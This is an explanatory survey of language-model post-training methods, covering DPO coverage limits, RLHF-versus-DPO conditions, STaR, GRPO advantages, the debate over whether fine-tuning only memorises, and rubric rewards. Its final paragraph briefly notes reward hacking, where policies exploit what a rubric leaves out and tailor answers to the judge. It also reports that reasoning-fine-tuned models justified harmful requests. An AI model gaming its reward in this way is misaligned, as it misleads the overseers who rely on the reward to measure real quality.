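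| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Mostly the unseen answer | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.69 |

In the second policy, A and B each have a tenth of their reference probability, so their implicit rewards are still equal and the loss is unchanged. But 90% of the time the policy answers C, which no one has judged, and its KL divergence from the reference is infinite. RLHF would avoid this policy because it measures the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, which would include C.

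Song and colleagues proved that offline DPO needs the reference policy to give every possible answer a reasonable probability. RLHF needs this only for answers that policies close to the reference might give, as long as the reward model's scores are bounded. If no score is larger than R in absolute value, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference stays below 2R/β. Real language models give almost every answer some probability, but it is often so small that DPO's guarantee is useless.

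They also explained why DPO often makes both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely. In an example adapted from theirs, a policy starts with equal probabilities for three answers, and the second answer's score is always midway between the other two. If training on comparisons that favour the second answer over the first raises the second's score by 1 relative to the first, the third's score rises by 2 relative to the first. The probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%, so the chosen answer has also fallen from its initial 33%. Whether this helps or harms the policy depends on whether the third answer really is better than the other two.

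Their remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss. The penalty is computed on new answers sampled from the policy, which need no labels. The table shows results for Reddit summaries, judged by GPT-4.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
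| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO had achieved in earlier work on the same task, so poor coverage probably explains only part of the gap.

### When the models are too weak

Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem requires both models to be flexible enough. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses the cases where one or both are not. The results in the table are for unlimited data and exact optimisation.

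| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if the two models have matching limits, otherwise either can win |

When the reward model is accurate but the policy network is limited, RLHF finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO may not, because it matches preferences instead of maximising reward, and fresh samples do not always solve this. When the reward model is poor, RLHF passes on its errors, while DPO avoids them. When both models have the same limits, online DPO can outperform RLHF and offline DPO if its new pairs are labelled accurately, because it learns about the current policy's answers.

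The team confirmed the main patterns with GPT-2 models trained to give harmless answers. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and online DPO won when they froze most of the reward model instead. They suggest that a weak reward model also explains why DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, but it can't be the whole explanation, because on film reviews DPO also beat PPO trained on the true reward.

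With limited data, DPO can do worse than a reward model even if both networks are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues proved this for two-token answers where the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's error shrinks in proportion to (k ln d)/n, and DPO's in proportion to d/n. For k = 5 and d = 1,000, k ln d is about 35, so DPO's error could be roughly 30 times as large. DPO's error is larger because a policy's choice of first token must also account for what comes next, which can depend on all the features. But the proof relies on a slow method of fitting the reward, and the guarantee for their faster method is too weak to prove an advantage over DPO. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, ordinary reward models predicted preferences better than DPO when data were scarce.

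### Narrowing the gap offline

Online training can also make matters worse. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested it with labels that were deliberately wrong. They also introduced DP3O, an offline method that borrows the judgement of a reward model without using fresh answers:

1. Fit an ordinary reward model to the comparisons.
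2. Use it to estimate the probability that a person would prefer the chosen answer in each pair.
3. Train the policy with the DPO loss, but replace the label of 100% with a mixture of 100% and this estimate.

If the reward model's estimate is 60% and the mixture is half and half, the policy's target is 80%. Close comparisons therefore change the policy less than clear ones.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth for scoring a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The table gives the average win rate against the starting model's answers and the chosen answers in the data. Iterative DPO is the online method and uses three rounds of fresh answers.

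| Method | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped | 45% of labels flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With correct labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO without new answers from the policy. The reward model therefore accounts for a good part of the online advantage in this experiment, and the new answers may account for the rest. When 45% of the labels were wrong, the reward model's rankings were close to random. Iterative DPO treated these rankings of new answers as certain, and each round after the first lowered the win rate further.

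Zhang and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on randomly flipped labels. The policy, trained as an implicit reward model, memorised them completely, while the ordinary reward model never did better than chance. This supports Swamy and colleagues' view that the reward model learns a simpler function. On a standard chat test with Llama-3-8B, DP3O did slightly better than DPO, with length-corrected win rates of 19.3% and 18.2% respectively.

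Fresh samples can also be worse than the existing data. In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, a 2026 study of image generators, supervised training scored higher on all five measures with people's preferred images from an existing dataset than with newly generated images. The new images were generally lower quality because the generator made them in only a few steps. For DPO, which learns from the difference between two images, fresh pairs worked better than existing ones.

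Cost is another reason to train offline, especially when every attempt involves many web searches. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained a research assistant on about 21,000 preference pairs instead of using online reinforcement learning. The assistant attempted each task several times in advance, a language model scored the attempts, and the two best and two worst formed up to four pairs per task.

A developer can also keep the judge and skip policy training, as in best-of-n sampling. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a version that learns to compare answers and then runs a tournament among the samples.

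The set of possible reward functions determines whether the comparisons can be learned from limited data. Hanneke and colleagues measured this set by the largest number of answer pairs for which it allows every combination of winners, and proved that learning is possible exactly when this number is finite. The theory covers only rewards that classify each answer as acceptable or not, and it requires people to mark every acceptable answer in each training example.

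## 2022 onwards: learning from examples or by trial and error when answers can be checked

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution to a maths problem or by running code against a set of tests. The reward is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so developers don't need a reward model. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

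A checker also makes it easier to compare imitation with reinforcement learning. When PPO and DPO give different results, errors in the reward model may be the reason. The same checker can select attempts to imitate or reward attempts as they are made, so both methods learn from the same judgments. However, most checkers test only the final answer, so they accept faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct one.

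### Copying the attempts that worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", had a language model learn from its own correct solutions:

1. Show the model a few worked examples, and have it write out its reasoning and answer for each training question.
2. Keep the attempts that reached the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint, and keep its new reasoning if it ends in that answer.
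4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, with the hints removed, and return to step 1 with the new model.

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 60.0% when fine-tuned to give answers without reasoning. A fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored 73.0%.

Without the hints, STaR is a form of success conditioning and, like a policy gradient without a baseline, learns nothing from a wrong answer, which has a reward of 0. The loop therefore stalls once the model stops solving new questions, which is why Zelikman and colleagues added the hints.

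The test had five options per question, so a blind guess passes the filter 20% of the time, along with the reasoning given for it. *EpiCaR* (2026) warns that this kind of training also often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), many later versions drop the hints and sample several answers to each question instead.

### Comparing attempts with one another

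Several answers to one question also provide a baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used this to simplify PPO. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the advantage

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer gets this advantage, and PPO's clipping limits the update as before.

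Suppose the model gives eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantages are

- Correct answers: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- Wrong answers: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46. The table shows how the balance changes with the difficulty of the question.

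| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no update | no update |

In GRPO, a rare success on a hard question has a large effect on the model, and so does a rare mistake on an easy one. The model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves. STaR without hints also can't learn from questions the model never solves.

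PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference policy, the value function and the reward model. GRPO needs no value function, and a checker replaces the reward model, so only the policy and the reference policy remain. Some developers also drop the KL penalty, and then they don't need the reference policy either.

### What wrong answers add

In the example with two correct answers, a filter would keep those two and discard the six wrong ones. GRPO makes the six wrong answers less likely, which raises the probability of other answers the model might have written.

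Penalising mistakes can protect correct methods that the model rarely uses. Suppose the model solves a problem by one correct method 20% of the time and by another 5% of the time, and makes the same mistake in the remaining 75%. The rarer method will be missing from about two-thirds of all batches of eight attempts. When it is missing, copying the successes makes the common method more likely and the rare one less likely, while penalising the mistake makes both more likely.

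Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones by training models on maths problems with only one or the other. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its correct answers raised pass@1, but the model scored lower than the starting model when k was more than eight. Training only on wrong answers matched or beat the starting model at every k up to 256, and often did as well as PPO or GRPO. Penalties can only shift a model towards answers it already gives some probability, so this result depends on starting with a model that knows a good deal of mathematics.

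*DeepSeekMath* also found that GRPO beat filtering fresh answers from the current model throughout training. But that GRPO run used graded scores from a reward model, while the filter used only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference. Late in training, filtering fresh answers also did much better than filtering answers from the starting model.

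Even wrong attempts can be worth copying, because many of their steps are sound. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), fine-tuning a model on 19,000 long solutions with wrong final answers greatly improved its results on a maths competition, though it did 5–10% worse across the tests than a model fine-tuned on the same number of correct solutions.

### Does fine-tuning only memorise?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the rules change after training. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt included the new rules each time.

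They first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B until it could do the tasks, then continued with either more fine-tuning or PPO, using equal compute for each. The table gives results under the new rules. The navigation figures are for single steps, not whole routes.

| Task | Starting point | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
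| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved results on the card game only slightly, and most of the contrast with fine-tuning comes from how badly fine-tuning did. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% after fine-tuning is also strange, since a model that had simply learned nothing new would have stayed near 80%.

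Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found a likely reason. They reran the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Models fine-tuned with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right" failed when the prompt required numbers instead. But when the researchers kept the new prompt and scored the old words as correct, the models did about as well as with the original prompt. They could still solve the puzzles but no longer followed the instructions, which had never varied in training. Using random words for the four moves in each training example largely fixed this. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped on larger puzzles, and with both changes fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning.

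Two studies from 2026 extend the reply to general reasoning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on long maths solutions first get worse at other subjects and then recover, so a short training run can understate how well the training generalises. With the same amount of training, a model that went through 2,500 solutions eight times scored 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 46.8% for one that went through 20,000 solutions once and 44.1% for the model before fine-tuning. Weaker models gained much less and tended to copy the length of the solutions without the method. The fine-tuned models were also less safe, because they more often justified harmful requests in their reasoning and then answered them.

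Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed to the amount of data as a reason reinforcement learning appears to generalise better than fine-tuning. Comparisons usually use one correct solution per question for fine-tuning but eight attempts per question for reinforcement learning. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on maths raised the average score on 12 tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one solution per question did worse. It nearly matched reinforcement learning when trained on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model produced during reinforcement learning, and matched it when trained on all 138,000 attempts, including the wrong ones. Fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when the training data came from a mixture of sources.

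Answer format may explain some of the original gap. On one multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it had stopped giving answers in the format the test required.

These replies refute the claim that fine-tuning can only memorise. They are weaker evidence that it can replace reinforcement learning, because their examples came mostly from models that had already been trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a model that they had first trained this way on each task. In Hou and colleagues' best mixture, 90% of the data came from the same model that they compared fine-tuning with.

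### New abilities or more reliable ones?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether reinforcement learning enables models to solve problems they couldn't solve before. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, with k in the hundreds. If a model solves each problem on 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. Suppose training raises the success rate to 60% on half of these problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Pass@1 then rises to 30%, while pass@256 falls to about 50%.

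In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of maths and science problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 tries. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256) fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

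Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. When the researchers read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in one test, they found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 did better at every k than it had before fine-tuning. The methods in those solutions were new to the fine-tuned model, though DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned through large-scale reinforcement learning.

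For someone who wants one good answer, raising the chance of getting it from 2% to 60% is most of what matters. The finding matters more for how far reinforcement learning can go, but it comes from fairly small models and short training runs, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest that part of the narrowing comes from rewarding successes too strongly.

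In principle, reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original pass@256. Suppose a problem needs two steps, each of which the model finds once in 1,000 attempts. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so practice on that problem alone will almost never produce a success to learn from. If training on easier problems first makes one of the steps reliable, the success rate rises to about one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning has some successes to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on an ordered series of tasks can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. They argue that reinforcement learning often improves reasoning the model can already reach, but that with enough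 guidance it can also make hard-to-reach reasoning accessible.

### Fine-tuning as preparation

Most developers use both methods, with fine-tuning first. Chu and colleagues found a practical reason for this order. Without any fine-tuning, their Llama model gave such rambling responses that the checker could not find an answer to reward, and every reinforcement learning run failed. After too much fine-tuning, the model kept following the rules in its fine-tuning examples, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

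The best fine-tuned model is often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*. They fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a range of loss functions, then trained them all further with identical reinforcement learning. The rankings changed a great deal. For one small model, the loss that gave the best score before reinforcement learning gave the worst score after it.

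Their explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to follow another model's solutions, while reinforcement learning improves the solutions it writes itself. A first step copied from the other model may be good only if that model's next steps follow, and the model being trained may rarely take those. The formula for the fine-tuning gradient is consistent with this. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a policy gradient whose reward is 1/π(y) for the demonstrated answer y and zero for every other answer. Here π(y) is the model's probability of producing y, so the implied reward is larger when the model is less likely to produce the demonstrated answer.

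Zhang and colleagues' remedy, PEAR, gives each token in an example a weight based on how plausible the student finds the rest of the solution:

weight = (student's probability of the rest) / (teacher's probability of the rest)

If the teacher would continue in the given way 72% of the time and the student 2%, the weight is about 0.03, and the token has little influence. The algorithm also limits how large or small the weights can get. The largest gain of its kind was on logic puzzles, where one model scored 38.3% after reinforcement learning when it was first fine-tuned with PEAR, compared with 13.1% when it was first fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

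Other researchers mix the stages. Jiang and colleagues describe one method that switches to imitation whenever the model does badly and back to reinforcement learning when it improves, and another that uses imitation only for the hardest questions, where the model has no successes of its own to learn from.

### Agents and luck

A web search or a customer, unlike a maths checker, can respond differently to the same action, so an assistant's success or failure doesn't reliably show whether it made a good decision.

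Suppose a customer asks about an order, and the assistant guesses which one without asking. A developer thinks it equally likely that guessing works 70% of the time or 40% of the time, and the true rate is 40%. One success raises the probability of the 70% rate to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or 64%. After ten guesses with four successes, that probability falls to 13%.

Now suppose that asking for the order number works 70% of the time, and that the assistant asks and guesses equally often. Guesses make up 36% of the successes, so filtering for successes still trains the assistant to guess, though less than before. In a large GRPO group, a lucky guess has an advantage of +0.90 and an unlucky one −1.11. The average advantage is −0.30 for guessing and +0.30 for asking. Individual updates are often wrong, but because failures count too, the updates favor asking on average over many attempts.

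Comparing the final results of repeated attempts doesn't show which part of a long conversation was lucky. Suppose half the customers have their details ready, and the assistant helps 90% of them but only 30% of the rest, for an average of 60%. If it succeeds with a prepared customer, subtracting the group average gives every message a credit of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, before scaling. With a value function that takes the customer's reply into account, the messages after that reply get only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. This is a reason to keep the value network, which GRPO removed. Another option is to use a simulator to run several attempts from the same point in the conversation, which isn't possible with real customers.

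Long tasks would be difficult even without luck. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies learning from recordings that each carry a single score for the whole episode. If the score is a sum of hidden rewards, the number of recordings needed to get within a fixed distance of the best total grows with the fourth power of the number of steps. If the score shows only whether all the steps succeeded, the number can double with each added step, as with a combination lock that opens only when every digit is right. Twenty steps could then take on the order of a million recordings. These are worst cases, and the environments in the proofs involve no chance, so luck would add to the difficulty.

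Experiments with agents have given encouraging results for reinforcement learning, but little evidence of how well it works when outcomes depend partly on luck. Chu and colleagues trained their navigation model on routes in New York and tested it in other cities, where reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 16.7% to 77.8% and more fine-tuning instead lowered it to 11.1%. But the streets stay the same between attempts, and Sokoban is also fully deterministic. *DeepDiver* (2025) applies GRPO to a model that searches the open web, which is closer to a setting where luck matters. The clearest tests of luck are still on small games such as Connect Four and 2048, where averaging over outcomes worked better than copying high-scoring attempts.

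### Rubrics for tasks no program can check

No program can run a test on medical advice or an essay. One approach is to break the judgement into a checklist, called a rubric, and have a language model mark each item. Gunjal and colleagues tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), with questions from medicine and science. A strong language model wrote a rubric for each question with the help of a reference answer, and labelled the items by importance. The simplest reward is the weighted share of items that an answer satisfies:

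reward = Σ (weight × item satisfied) / Σ weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a weight of 5 to telling the patient to seek urgent care, and 1 each to explaining possible causes and using plain language. An answer that tells the patient in plain language to seek urgent care, but doesn't explain possible causes, earns 6/7, or 0.86. An answer that explains possible causes in plain language but never mentions urgent care earns 2/7, or 0.29.

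The researchers also tried a second reward, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one overall score. They trained models with GRPO, and this reward gave the best results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. It did better than a reward based on overall scores from a judge that had no rubric. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, written by doctors, so the test suits models trained this way.

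A rubric makes the standard explicit, so an expert who disagrees with an item can change it. But someone still has to choose the items and their weights, and the policy can exploit whatever the rubric leaves out. The judge is also a learned model, so there is again a risk of overoptimisation, and a reward-seeking model can tailor its answers to the judge.
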